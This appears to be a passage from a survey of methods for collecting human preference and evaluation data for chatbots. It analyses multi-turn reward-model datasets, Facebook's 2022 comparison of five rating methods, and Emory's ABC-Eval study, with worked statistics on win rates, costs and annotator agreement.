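Developers who publish their methods still mostly compare alternative replies to the same context. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 40,000 human-labelled comparisons from NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair, comparing only the last assistant reply. The contexts averaged 3.5 turns.

The user messages came from existing logs, and models wrote new versions of the assistant's earlier replies, so these raters' choices can't steer the conversation or make the contexts drift. But the users had been responding to the original replies, so a message such as "explain your second point" may no longer fit the text before it.

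Other projects have kept the live chat. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. Participants chose among four replies at each of two to four turns and wrote every message after the first themselves. They also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and these explanations may show that a rater was thinking about where the conversation would go.

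In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its open language models, the Allen Institute for AI says that the two conversations in a multi-turn preference pair differ only in the last turn, because otherwise it could be unclear which turns are better. For example, a single label can't record that one conversation has the better second reply and the other has the better third. Only 10,000 of the 259,922 prompts in this preference data, or less than 4%, were multi-turn.

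In the multi-turn pairs for Olmo 3, a strong model wrote the preferred reply and a weak model wrote the rejected one. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another language model, describes a similar method that uses a large and a small model and makes one training example from every assistant reply in a conversation. Neither method uses human raters, but both keep the unit of Anthropic's 2022 data, a choice between two replies at a single turn.

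### Adding pairs that differ over several turns

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, tested whether a lack of conversation-level contrasts in training data weakens reward models. They expected human comparisons of long conversations to cost too much, so they generated pairs of conversations automatically.

Their method starts with the opening turns of a conversation from an existing dataset and makes two copies. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then continues each copy for up to five turns, playing both user and assistant. In the copy that will count as better, it answers the user normally. In the other, it invents a different but related request and writes a good answer to that one. The transcript omits the invented request, so the assistant seems to miss the point at every turn. The conversations diverge because the two simulated users respond to different answers.

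The researchers trained two reward models, both based on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They trained the first on about 73,000 ordinary pairs, most of which had a single turn or differed only in the last reply, and the second on the same pairs plus about 31,000 synthetic ones. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the second didn't benefit from longer training.

Li and colleagues compared the reward models using a procedure called best-of-N. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote N candidate replies, with N set to 2, 4 or 8, and the conversation continued from the reply that the reward model scored highest. The reward model thus did the choosing that a human worker does in Anthropic's interface. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and then judged which finished conversation was better, reading each pair in both orders.

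The judge preferred the conversations guided by the reward model trained with the extra pairs, both for opening prompts from Anthropic's data and for those from UltraInteract, another public collection. The advantage generally grew with N, as expected if the better reward model benefits from having more replies to choose from.

The researchers also ran both models on RewardBench, a test that mostly checks whether a reward model picks the better of two replies to a single message. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

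| RewardBench category | Ordinary pairs | With synthetic pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Difficult chat | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Safety | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Reasoning | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| Overall | 85.7 | 87.2 |

The synthetic conversations did no serious harm to single-turn judgments. The improvement in reasoning is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer3-Preference, regard RewardBench as outdated, partly because correct and incorrect answers to its mathematics problems have different formatting. A reward model can therefore score higher on those problems by learning to favour one format.

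The larger doubt is what caused the improvement. Li and colleagues did not train a third model with 31,000 synthetic pairs that differed only in the last reply, so the benefit could come from contrasts over several turns, longer contexts or simply more varied data. Gemini 1.5 Pro also generated the training pairs, simulated the user and judged the results, so the reward model may have learned to favor replies that Gemini rates highly. Human judges would have made the result more convincing.

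The synthetic pairs also leave out the hardest case, in which a reply looks worse at first but leads to a better conversation, as when a question about the dinner budget results in a more suitable menu. In each pair, one conversation is worse at nearly every turn, for a reason that a rater could notice by looking at any single reply. *MUSIC* is therefore evidence that multi-turn training pairs can help, but much weaker evidence that reward models can learn to value a reply for its later consequences.

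Developers may be able to get some of the same benefit without comparing whole conversations. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) put synthetic earlier turns before existing prompts, so each preference pair still compared two replies to the final request, but with a longer context. They mixed these with conversations in which a language model played the user, and added 20,000 conversations from the mix to the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

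To measure the effect, they had GPT-4.1 choose between the model's reply at the end of a conversation and the same model's reply to the final request alone. The reply from the conversation won 35.0% of the time without the extra data and 44.2% with it, where 50% would mean that the earlier turns did no harm. Against a fixed set of replies from an older GPT-4 model, the extra data raised the win rate from 37.4% to 43.4% in conversations, but only from 42.8% to 44.7% on single requests, so most of the gain was specific to conversations. With 10,000 of the mixed conversations, the model improved on the first measure, but on the second its conversation score still trailed its single-request score by about as much as before.

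These results make it more likely that ordinary preference data is weak partly because it has too few long contexts, which developers can correct while still comparing only final replies. But Graf and colleagues kept the earlier turns fixed and judged only the final reply, so their test didn't measure how well the model chooses when to ask a question first, or how its own earlier answers affect later turns.

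## Five ways to compare chatbots: Facebook's 2022 experiment

Developers who are comparing two finished chatbots, rather than collecting training data, want a rating method that can detect a real difference in people's preferences without too many hours of paid work. A method that readily detects differences has high sensitivity. In 2022, Smith and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, compared the sensitivity of five rating methods on the same small set of chatbots.

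### The five methods

The conversations were small talk. A crowd worker received two sentences describing a character to play. Every chat opened with the worker saying "Hi!" and ended once the worker and the chatbot had each spoken six times.

| Method | What the rater judges | Who rates |
|---|---|---|
| Turn comparison | Two candidate replies at every turn, one from each chatbot | The participant |
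| Dialogue comparison | Two finished chats between a person and a chatbot | A reader |
| Self-chat comparison | Two finished chats, in each of which a chatbot talks to itself | A reader |
| Turn scores | Every reply from one chatbot, with a yes or no | The participant |
| Dialogue scores | A whole chat with one chatbot, from 1 to 5 | The participant |

In the turn comparison, the worker picked one of two replies and the chat continued from it, much as in Anthropic's interface. The dialogue comparison reused chats that other workers had held with a single chatbot. Self-chats are cheap to produce because they need no human partner, but they can't show how a chatbot performs with a person. Raters in all three comparisons also wrote a short reason for each choice.

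The turn scores and dialogue scores came from the same chats. The worker marked each reply as it arrived and gave the overall scores at the end. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the two sets of scores more alike.

In each comparison of two dialogues, workers answered one of three questions: which speaker they would rather talk to for a long conversation (preference), which sounded more human, or which was more interesting. Workers who compared turns answered the same questions about the next reply, also one at a time. Workers who gave scores answered all three questions, but when scoring single replies they marked them as "engaging" instead of stating a preference.

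### Three pairs of similar chatbots

Every pair included BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other chatbot in each pair differed from it in one respect.

In the length pair, the opponent was the same trained model with only the minimum reply length changed. BlenderBot had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in each reply, while the opponent's minimum was 0, according to the settings that Smith and colleagues released. In the size pair, the opponent had only 90 million parameters. In the fine-tuning pair, the opponent was as large as BlenderBot and was also trained on Reddit posts, but it wasn't trained further on purpose-made dialogues as BlenderBot was.

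The researchers expected BlenderBot to be the better chatbot in every pair, so they treated a higher win rate for BlenderBot as a sign of a more sensitive method. They let each worker hold only one chat for each combination of chatbot pair and question, or one per chatbot when giving scores. If a worker failed the quality checks, for example by writing offensive or repeated messages, the researchers removed that worker's ratings from all five methods.

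### The best method changed with the pair

The table shows BlenderBot's win rate in percent. Workers who gave scores never chose between two chatbots, so the researchers drew ratings at random from each chatbot's chats and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher. The turn comparison figures leave out the first reply and give the share of chats in which BlenderBot won most of the remaining turns. The turn scores leave out the first two replies.

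| Pair and question | Turn comparison | Dialogue comparison | Self-chat comparison | Turn scores | Dialogue scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: preference | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| Length: more human | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| Length: more interesting | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Size: preference | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| Size: more human | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| Size: more interesting | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
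| Fine-tuning: preference | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning: more human | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
| Fine-tuning: more interesting | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

On the fine-tuning pair, turn comparison did best by a wide margin, with 93% for preference compared with 70% for dialogue comparison. Smith and colleagues think this is because the model trained only on Reddit often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Someone who has just written a message will easily notice such a reply, especially beside a sensible one. Someone reading a finished chat may overlook it, and a worker giving scores has no better reply to compare it with.

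The workers' written reasons fit this explanation. Those who chose BlenderBot's replies often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges", while those who chose the other model's replies more often mentioned a particular topic, such as robots or Paris.

On the length pair, turn and dialogue comparison gave similar results for preference (74% and 77%), and both separated the chatbots far more clearly than scoring did. Workers who saw one chatbot at a time marked 70% of BlenderBot's replies as engaging and 71% of its opponent's. The researchers suggest that a difference in length is much easier to see side by side, especially across two whole conversations.

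This makes it less clear that the extra sensitivity is useful. Ordinary users see one reply at a time, and a comparison may lead raters to give length more weight than users would. Some workers preferred shorter replies and explained their choices with words such as "simple", "short" and "direct".

The methods differed less on the size pair. BlenderBot's win rate on preference was 49% by turn comparison, 56% by dialogue comparison and 60% by dialogue scores. The researchers suggest that such a small difference between chatbots shows more clearly over a whole conversation. The workers' reasons don't help test this explanation, because the workers used much the same kinds of words for both chatbots.

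In other cases, turn comparison can detect a difference in model size. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (2023), Liu, Lange and colleagues had workers choose at every turn between two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 345 million. The larger version won 61% of 197 turns. Facebook's result may therefore reflect its two chatbots more than any general rule about size.

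### How winner-takes-all counting enlarges a lead

BlenderBot's 93% in the fine-tuning pair is the share of chats it won. Workers chose its reply at 82% of turns after the first, and the researchers then awarded each chat to the chatbot that had won more of its turns. They call this winner-takes-all counting.

Suppose that chatbots A and B meet in five chats, with five counted turns in each.

| Chat | Turns won by A | Turns won by B | Chat goes to |
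|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Total | 15 of 25 (60%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | A in 4 of 5 (80%) |

A won 60% of the turns but 80% of the chats. Both percentages come from the same choices by the workers, although the seven turns that B won in chats 1 to 4 add nothing to B's share of chats.

The size of the effect follows from probability. If A wins each turn with probability p, independently of the other turns, its chance of winning at least three out of five is

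10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to 0.68 when p is 0.60, and to 0.96 when p is 0.82, as in the fine-tuning pair. The second figure is slightly more than the 93% that the researchers observed, so the counting rule alone could account for the whole rise from 82% to 93%.

These are BlenderBot's win rates on preference, in percent, under each way of counting.

| Pair | All six turns | Without the first turn | Winner-takes-all, without the first turn | Dialogue comparison |
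|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 63 | 67 | 74 | 77 |
| Size | 48 | 52 | 49 | 56 |
| Fine-tuning | 80 | 82 | 93 | 70 |

The dialogue comparison figures are shares of individual judgments, so it is fairer to compare them with the share of turns won than with the share of chats won. Measured by turns won, turn comparison is 12 points ahead of dialogue comparison on fine-tuning instead of 23, and 10 points behind on length instead of 3.

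A higher win rate is also not always stronger evidence. The turn comparisons averaged 231 ratings for each pair and question, or about 195 without the first turn, from about 39 chats. The strength of a result can be measured in standard errors, the typical size of a chance error. If the ratings are independent, winning 67% of 195 turns is nearly five standard errors above an even split, while winning 74% of 39 chats is only three above it.

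Smith and colleagues found the same drawback in practice. Winner-takes-all counting increased the number of chats they needed for a significant result, so they left it out of their time estimates for the turn methods. It also made results less repeatable. To measure this, they divided the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of work and calculated how much the win rate varied between blocks. For the size pair, the standard deviation was 8 points when they counted turns and 24 points when they counted chats, which is much larger than the difference between 49% and 56%.

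### What the judgments cost

Turn comparison took an average of 5.73 hours of workers' time to compare one pair of chatbots on one question, and dialogue comparison took 6.03. Collecting both turn and dialogue scores took 4.39 hours per chatbot for all three questions. Comparing two chatbots on all three questions would therefore take about 17 hours by turn comparison, 18 by dialogue comparison and 9 by scores. The gap widens with more chatbots if every pair must be compared.

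The methods produced different numbers of judgments, so the hours alone don't show which is most efficient. Dialogue comparison averaged 324 ratings per pair and question. The chats with a single chatbot produced an average of 411 turn scores but only 68 dialogue scores for each question. Both kinds of score also depended heavily on the day of collection, so the researchers had to test all four chatbots at the same time.

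The researchers also estimated how many hours each method would need to find a statistically significant difference. They used the usual 5% level, at which two equally good chatbots would produce a false winner once in 20 tests. They published the results as curves and didn't list the hours. The curves roughly follow the win rates, so the quickest method again depended on which two chatbots were being compared.

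The published averages allow a rough calculation of the times for preference. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a lead of 1.96 standard errors, and with n judgments of an evenly matched pair the standard error is 0.5/√n. If a chatbot wins a share p of the judgments, its lead should become significant after about

n = (0.98 / (p − 0.5))²

judgments. Dividing n by the average number of usable judgments per hour gives these estimates.

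| Pair | Turn comparison | Dialogue comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9 judgments, about 20 minutes | 24 judgments, about 30 minutes |
| Length | 33 judgments, about 1 hour | 13 judgments, about 15 minutes |
| Size | 2,400 judgments, about 70 hours | 270 judgments, about 5 hours |

Real projects would need longer, partly because workers must first pass a training exercise. The 70-hour estimate is especially uncertain. If BlenderBot's true share of turns were 54% instead of 52%, 600 judgments would be enough. Still, the estimates suggest that the choice of method matters much more when the chatbots are close than when one is plainly worse, where it matters little because either method would detect the difference within an hour.

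Dialogue comparison is fast partly because each chat can be used many times. With N chats from each chatbot, researchers can form N² pairs, so 20 chats from each would provide up to 400 comparisons. But one unusually good chat would then appear in 20 of them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of chats may not represent a chatbot fairly. Their significance test treats every comparison as independent, which makes results based on repeated chats look more certain than they are.

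### Why late replies weigh more in the overall score

Because workers gave turn scores and dialogue scores in the same chats, the researchers could check which replies mattered most to the final score. They averaged each worker's answers across the three questions and fitted a linear regression:

final score = b₀ + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b₆t₆

Here t₁ is the worker's score for the first reply, t₂ for the second, and so on. The coefficient b₆ measures how much the final score tends to rise with the sixth reply's score, with the other five scores held constant. The coefficients were generally larger for later replies.

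Psychologists have found two effects that could distort an overall judgment. Early information has more influence in the primacy effect, while the latest information does in the recency effect, which is stronger when people judge immediately. The workers gave their final scores straight after the sixth reply, so psychologists would predict a recency effect. The first reply only had to answer "Hi!", so it may not have made a strong first impression.

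Smith and colleagues describe recency as a possible explanation, but the regression can't establish it. Late replies may have deserved more weight. For the model trained only on Reddit, the share of replies that workers marked as engaging fell from 67% at the first turn to 46% at the sixth, so its later replies showed its faults more clearly. A worker tired of a chatbot's repetition might also mark down both the fifth reply and the whole chat, even if neither score influenced the other. Ghazarian and colleagues found a similar pattern in Alexa chats, with the same uncertainty about its cause.

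Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inserting the same bad reply early in some chats and late in others, and by having some workers wait before giving their overall score. If recency is the cause, the late reply should lower scores more than the early one, and waiting should reduce the difference.

### Pooling turn and dialogue comparisons

Since each method had its own weak pair, the researchers tried combining them. They mixed judgments from the turn comparison with judgments from the self-chat comparison in a ratio of 1 to 5. Their published results match a simple weighted average:

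pooled win rate = (turn win rate + 5 × self-chat win rate) / 6

The pooled win rate for preference in the fine-tuning pair was (82 + 5 × 66) / 6, or about 69%. It was 80% for the length pair and 54% for the size pair.

Pooling kept most of the dialogue method's strength in the length comparison but lost most of the turn method's strength in the fine-tuning comparison. The pooled win rate of 69% for fine-tuning was only 3 points above the self-chat result, and far below the 82% of turns or 93% of chats that BlenderBot had won under the turn method. Because an average lies between the two numbers that go into it, pooling can protect a developer from relying entirely on the worse method but can't give a higher win rate than the better one.

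The pooled figure is also hard to interpret because it mixes judgments of replies with judgments of conversations. If people preferred one chatbot's replies and the other's conversations, pooling could produce a result near 50% and hide both preferences. Reporting the two figures separately would avoid this.

Here the turn and dialogue scores described the same chat, so the researchers could average them for each conversation after converting the 1-to-5 scale to a range from 0 to 1. When turn scores had a fifth or a tenth of the weight of dialogue scores, the average reached significance slightly sooner than dialogue scores alone and much sooner than turn scores alone.

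### The assumption that BlenderBot was better

The study's measure of sensitivity depends on the assumption that BlenderBot is the better chatbot. If two chatbots are equally good, a method that gives 50% is right, but it looks insensitive by this measure. The assumption is weakest for the size pair, because earlier self-chat comparisons found no significant difference between those two chatbots. The turn comparison's 49% could therefore be closer to the truth than the 60% from dialogue scores.

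The assumption also influenced which turns the researchers counted. Annotators preferred BlenderBot's first reply only 40% of the time in the length pair and 26% in the size pair, where its smaller opponent more often began with "Hi" or "Hello". Smith and colleagues dropped the first turn from their main turn comparison results. They dropped the first two from the turn scores to maximize BlenderBot's advantage.

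The researchers had some reason to drop the greeting turn, since early pleasantries may reveal little about a chatbot's quality. But a win rate of 26% shows that workers had a clear opinion about the greeting. Dropping it raised BlenderBot's share in the size pair from 48% to 52%, which changed the winner. The researchers also could not remove the greeting from a reader's impression of a whole dialogue, so only the turn methods received this adjustment.

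Liu and colleagues at Amazon criticize the Facebook study for assuming a ranking in advance. They also object to collecting data until a result becomes significant, because this doesn't ensure that a study is large enough to detect a real difference reliably. They instead calculated the sample size before most of their experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in win rates, they needed 196 turns when workers had to choose one of two replies, and 667 when workers could accept both or neither. They too dropped first turns, but in every test and without assuming a ranking.

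Their results support Facebook's finding that turn scores for a single chatbot are a weak way to compare systems. Workers who saw one reply at a time accepted 94% of replies from the smaller GPT-2 model and 83% to 87% from the three larger ones, even though the smaller model had lost in the direct comparison. But each of these rates came from only 11 to 13 chats.

The Amazon study also suggests that forced choices can exaggerate a difference. In one pair, the win rates were 62% and 38% when workers had to choose. When they could accept both replies or neither, the rates were 58% and 48% in one version of the test and 58% and 46% in another. Facebook's turn comparison forced a choice every time, which may have increased its sensitivity but also exaggerated small differences.

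### Participants judged turns, but readers judged dialogues

Participants judged the turns and readers judged the dialogues, so the gap between 93% and 70% could come partly from who was rating. When Liu and colleagues had expert readers judge replies from 60 of their chats, the readers agreed only moderately with the participants (agreement between 0.44 and 0.51).

The workers who gave turn scores were also participants, but their scores gave BlenderBot only 64% on preference in the fine-tuning pair, so taking part was not enough by itself to produce the high win rate. The advantage seems to need a direct comparison, but the study can't show whether the person comparing must also be a participant. To find out, researchers could show readers the same pairs of replies that participants chose between. If readers favoured BlenderBot as often as participants did, the participant's role would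 explain little of the gap.

Chance also affected the dialogue comparison more, because different workers playing different characters may have led the two chats in different directions. This noise pulls the win rate towards 50%, even if readers judge well.

### Small talk with old chatbots

BlenderBot's replies averaged only about 20 tokens, so a reader could read two whole chats quickly. An assistant today may write hundreds of words in one reply, and reading two long conversations would take far more time. Turn and dialogue comparison may therefore no longer take similar effort, as they did in 2022. Incoherent replies like those that made turn comparison so effective are also much rarer now, so developers more often compare models of similar quality, as in the size pair.

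Small talk also has no task that a chatbot can complete or fail, so none of the five methods had to reward a useful early question or penalize a mistake that ruins the result, like the almond cake in the dinner example.

Smith and colleagues say their broader conclusions would need to be tested on many more pairs of chatbots. They used one pair for each kind of difference, so a pattern they attribute to length, size or fine-tuning could be specific to those two models. Researchers at Emory University later ranked the methods differently.

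## What turn and dialogue ratings cost and explain: Emory's study of 400 conversations

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch and colleagues at Emory University compared four rating methods on one set of chats. Readers rated the chats under every method, so the results don't mix the effect of the method with the effect of taking part in the chat, as Facebook's did. The researchers also examined each method's cost and how well its labels explained the opinions of the people who had chatted.

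### Four methods on the same chats

Forty-six undergraduates held 400 chats on any topic they liked, 100 with each of four chatbots from 2020 and 2021. A chat averaged 30 messages, about 15 from the chatbot. After each chat, the student scored it from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on seven narrower qualities, including relevance, consistency and emotional understanding. After every second chat, the student also chose the better of the last two on each of these eight measures.

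Paid readers then judged the transcripts in four ways. For dialogue scores, they rated a whole chat from 1 to 5 on the eight qualities. For dialogue comparisons, they read two chats and chose the better one on each quality, or neither. For turn scores, they rated every chatbot reply from 1 to 5. For the researchers' own method, Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation (ABC-Eval), they answered yes or no to whether each reply showed each of 16 specific behaviours, such as getting a fact wrong or ignoring what the user had just said.

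The readers came from a pool of 125 workers at the annotation company SurgeHQ who had done well on earlier projects. Before starting a behaviour task, they labelled three practice chats and saw their mistakes explained. The third chat was also a test, on which they could make at most two mistakes, or one if the task was among the two easiest. Finch and colleagues had hoped to use students and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as well, at half the pay. In a two-week trial on five chats, too few students took part and too few Turk workers passed the training. The results therefore come from carefully selected workers, and a project with cheaper labour may not reproduce them.

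A different worker repeated all the labels for 100 of the chats and 50 of the pairs, which allowed the researchers to measure agreement.

### What the minutes include

The table shows the median time for each method and its cost at $20 an hour. The last two columns are calculated from the average of about 15 chatbot replies per chat.

| Method | Minutes | Cost | Judgments | Seconds per judgment |
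|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue scores, eight qualities | 2.8 | $0.94 | 8 | 21 |
| Dialogue comparison, eight qualities | 4.4 per pair | $1.45 per pair | 8 | 33 |
| Turn scores, eight qualities | 19.9 | $6.65 | about 120 | 10 |
| Behaviour labels, all 16 | 25.6 | $8.53 | about 240 | 6 |

The paper lists the comparison time as 4.4 minutes per dialogue, but its estimate of $290 for all 400 dialogues is correct only if the 4.4 minutes covers a pair. Comparison was therefore the fastest method, at about 2.2 minutes per dialogue.

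The researchers recommended a smaller set of behaviour labels that takes 15.2 minutes and costs $5.06. They chose these labels because they did well on the study's 400 conversations, so the set may do less well on others.

Turn scores took seven times as long to collect as dialogue scores, in large part because the researchers split the turn scoring into eight tasks. In each task, a worker went through the whole chat and scored every reply on a single quality. Each task took about 2.5 minutes on average, and all eight took 19.9 minutes. A worker needed slightly longer than 2.5 minutes to give all eight dialogue scores after one reading. A developer who only wants to know about overall quality would therefore need far less than seven times as much worker time for turn scores as for dialogue scores.

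*Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense* (Finch, 2024) describes a pilot that led the researchers to divide up the behaviour labels. Annotators had to keep 17 labels in mind at once and reached an alpha of only 0.18. After the researchers split the labels into six small tasks, alpha rose to 0.49. Some of the rise came from using more graduate students, but among graduate students alone alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The instructions and the chats also changed between the pilots, so the split may not explain all of that improvement.

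These times exclude training and the chat itself. Holding a chat took about eight minutes, which would add $2.69 at the same hourly rate. A newly collected chat would then cost $3.63 with dialogue scores and $9.34 with turn scores, which is about 2.6 times as much, compared with seven times as much when the transcripts already exist.

### Agreement depended on the question more than the unit

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports how much SurgeHQ workers agreed when evaluating whole chats. Alpha ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 for dialogue scores and from 0.10 to 0.51 for comparisons. On overall quality, it was 0.29 for scores and 0.47 for comparisons.

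Workers agreed more on most of the behaviour labels. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, give enough detail about nine of them to calculate alpha. For self-contradiction, two workers disagreed on 6.9% of replies, and each marked about 6.2% of them. Chance disagreement would be 2 × 0.062 × 0.938, or 11.6%, so

α = 1 − 0.069 / 0.116 ≈ 0.41

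The same calculation gives 0.55 for repetition and 0.65 for incorrect facts, and self-contradiction is the lowest of the nine. All of these are still below the usual threshold of 0.67.

Turn scores from 1 to 5 had about as little agreement as the two dialogue-level methods, so the study doesn't show that turns are easier to agree on than dialogues. A yes-or-no question with a precise definition seems to help, or the training that came with it. The researchers describe practice chats only for the behaviour labels, and workers with similar training might also have agreed more on dialogue scores.

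### How many differences each method found

For each question, Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level. They used 32 chats per chatbot for the scores and behaviour labels, and 32 comparisons per pair.

| Method | Average number of differences found, out of six | On overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour labels | 3.3 | not asked |
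| Turn scores | 3.3 | 4 |
| Dialogue scores | 2.3 | 1 |
| Dialogue comparisons | 0.8 | 1 |

Among the individual behaviour labels, the one for incorrect facts separated all six pairs of chatbots, the one for self-contradiction separated five, and the one for contradicting the user separated only one. The label for antisocial replies separated none, because the chatbots were almost never offensive. Nobody knows how many pairs differed on each quality, so a low count can mean either that the method was insensitive or that the chatbots were similar.

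Part of the advantage of turn-level methods is statistical. Thirty-two chats contain about 480 chatbot replies but produce only 32 dialogue scores on each quality. As in Anthropic's data, though, labels from one chat are worth less than labels from separate chats. If ρ is the correlation between labels within a chat and m is the number of replies per chat, then n replies are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

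independent ones. With ρ = 0.1 and m = 15, the 480 replies are worth 200. That is still far more than 32, but a test that counts every reply as independent, as the standard test of proportions does, will find differences too easily.

### Why comparisons did worst here

Dialogue comparison had been among the better methods at Facebook, where it averaged 324 ratings for each pair and question. Emory had about a tenth as many. With 32 comparisons and no ties, one chatbot must win at least 23, or 72%, for the result to be significant. With 324, about 56% is enough. Only three of the nine win rates from Facebook's readers would have met the Emory threshold.

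Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the dialogue scores came from equally few chats per chatbot and showed three times as many differences. A comparison records which chat was better but not by how much, and the researchers' test ignores ties.

The length of the chats probably mattered too. Someone comparing two Emory chats had to keep about 60 messages in mind, compared with 24 at Facebook. The questions also differed. Smith and colleagues asked for broad impressions, while most of the Emory questions concerned a particular quality, such as whether replies gave specific information, and answering those properly means searching both transcripts for evidence. The agreement figures only partly support this explanation. Workers agreed more on which chat had higher overall quality (0.47) than on which was more informative (0.19) or more engaging (0.10), but they agreed most on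 consistency (0.51), which is also a narrow question. Each figure is based on only about 50 pairs, so some of this variation is surely chance.

The choice of chatbots may also have helped Facebook. The chatbots in each of its pairs differed in one deliberate way, while the four Emory chatbots differed in many, so a reader comparing two of them could find reasons to prefer either.

The measured gaps between chatbots also varied more across evaluator groups with comparisons than with dialogue scores. Finch and colleagues found this in a follow-up in which three chatbot developers and eight students who had not taken part in the chats rated some of the same material. Under both methods, the developers saw larger differences between the chatbots than anyone else did, but there were only three of them, so this could reflect personal taste.

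### How well the labels predicted participants' opinions

A reliable label may not measure anything users care about. To find out whether the readers' labels did, Finch and colleagues used them to predict the students' own ratings of overall quality. They measured how well each label predicted these ratings with R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the label accounts for.

No single label explained more than about a tenth of the variation in how much students liked the chats, according to the chart in Finch's dissertation. Behaviour labels usually explained more than turn or dialogue scores for similar qualities, and comparisons explained the least. The most useful labels concerned emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and violations of common sense. Whether the chatbot displayed knowledge had little relation to whether the student liked the chat.

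Students and SurgeHQ workers showed low agreement when they scored the overall quality of the same chats (alpha = 0.23), and even lower agreement on comparisons (alpha = 0.16). These ratings would therefore be hard to predict, even for a careful reader.

When the researchers combined all the labels from each method, the behaviour labels explained more of the variation in the students' ratings than the labels from any other method. Some of that lead may come from the number of labels, since there were 16 behaviours but only seven qualities for each of the other methods. With 400 chats, a regression on k meaningless labels will on average appear to explain k/399 of the variation, which is about 4% for 16 labels and 2% for seven.

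The study shows that behaviour labels predict a student's opinion better than scores for qualities such as relevance and consistency. Neither analysis used the readers' own scores for overall quality as a predictor, so the study doesn't show whether behaviour labels do better than asking a reader how good the chat was.

### Why the dialogue scores overlapped

To see whether each label added something new, the researchers started with all the labels from one method and removed them one at a time, always dropping the one whose removal worsened the prediction least. If two labels carry the same information, dropping one barely worsens the prediction.

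Suppose that two labels each correlate at 0.3 with the student's rating, and at ρ with each other. Either one alone has an R² of 0.09. Together they have

R² = 2 × 0.3² / (1 + ρ)

If the labels are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the combined figure is 0.18, twice what one label gives. If they correlate at 0.8, it is 0.10, so the second label adds only about 0.01.

Dialogue-level scores and comparisons behaved more like the second case, while many of the behaviour labels and turn scores continued to add information of their own. The likely reason is the halo effect that Müller and colleagues found among readers of film conversations. After 30 messages, a reader who doesn't clearly remember particular replies will let a general impression influence the scores for relevance, consistency and emotional understanding. A worker who labels replies one by one judges a specific piece of text each time, so if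 a reply is kind but factually wrong, the two labels will record both.

However, how the work was divided could have produced the same pattern. One worker gave all eight dialogue scores in a single sitting, while turn scores for different qualities came from separate tasks and often from different people. As in the Alexa study, some of the correlation may therefore come from how strict each worker was. Having a different person give each dialogue score would show how much of the correlation comes from rating whole dialogues, but it would remove most of the method's price advantage.

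### Labelling faults that span several turns

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), like Smith and colleagues, object in *ACUTE-EVAL* that judging single turns misses faults such as repetition. That is true if the rater sees only one exchange, but not if the rater labels each reply after reading everything before it.

Three of the ABC-Eval labels are for such faults. A worker marks a reply if it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, contradicts or misremembers something the user said, or needlessly repeats information. In one of the chats, a user mentions having a younger brother, and the chatbot later asks whether the user is older than the brother. The question is sensible by itself and is a fault only because the user has already answered it. The worker can mark it at the reply where it happens. In the dinner example, assistant B's four replies would get the labels no, no, no and yes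 for misremembering the user, which records what went wrong and where.

Workers marked about 6% of replies as self-contradictions. If each reply independently had a 6% chance of being marked, about 60% of chats with 15 chatbot replies would contain at least one self-contradiction (1 − 0.94¹⁵). The self-contradiction label distinguished five of the six pairs of chatbots, while turn scores and dialogue scores for consistency each distinguished two and comparisons distinguished one. Checking a chat for all three faults cost $0.87.

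These labels are much less dependable for any particular reply. The released data includes two sets of labels for 108 chats. Each worker marked about 101 of the 1,634 replies in these chats as self-contradictions, but they agreed on only about 45. Some contradictions are a matter of interpretation, and others are easy to miss because the earlier statement may be 20 messages back. A chatbot's overall rate can still be informative, since workers probably miss contradictions about equally often for every chatbot.

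Software could make this kind of checking cheaper. When Finch and colleagues tested the language model GPT-3.5 in 2023, it cost about two cents to label one behaviour in one chat, while a person cost between $0.29 and $1.96. Its labels for self-contradiction had an F1 of 0.21 against human labels, while two people's labels had an F1 of 0.44 against each other. Models have improved so much since then that GPT-3.5's score is mainly of historical interest, but the price difference gives developers a reason to automate the work.

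Turn labels work less well for a fault that doesn't belong to any one reply, such as the constant long-windedness that ComperDial's raters noticed, because the worker has no obvious reply to mark.

### When an overall score may be enough

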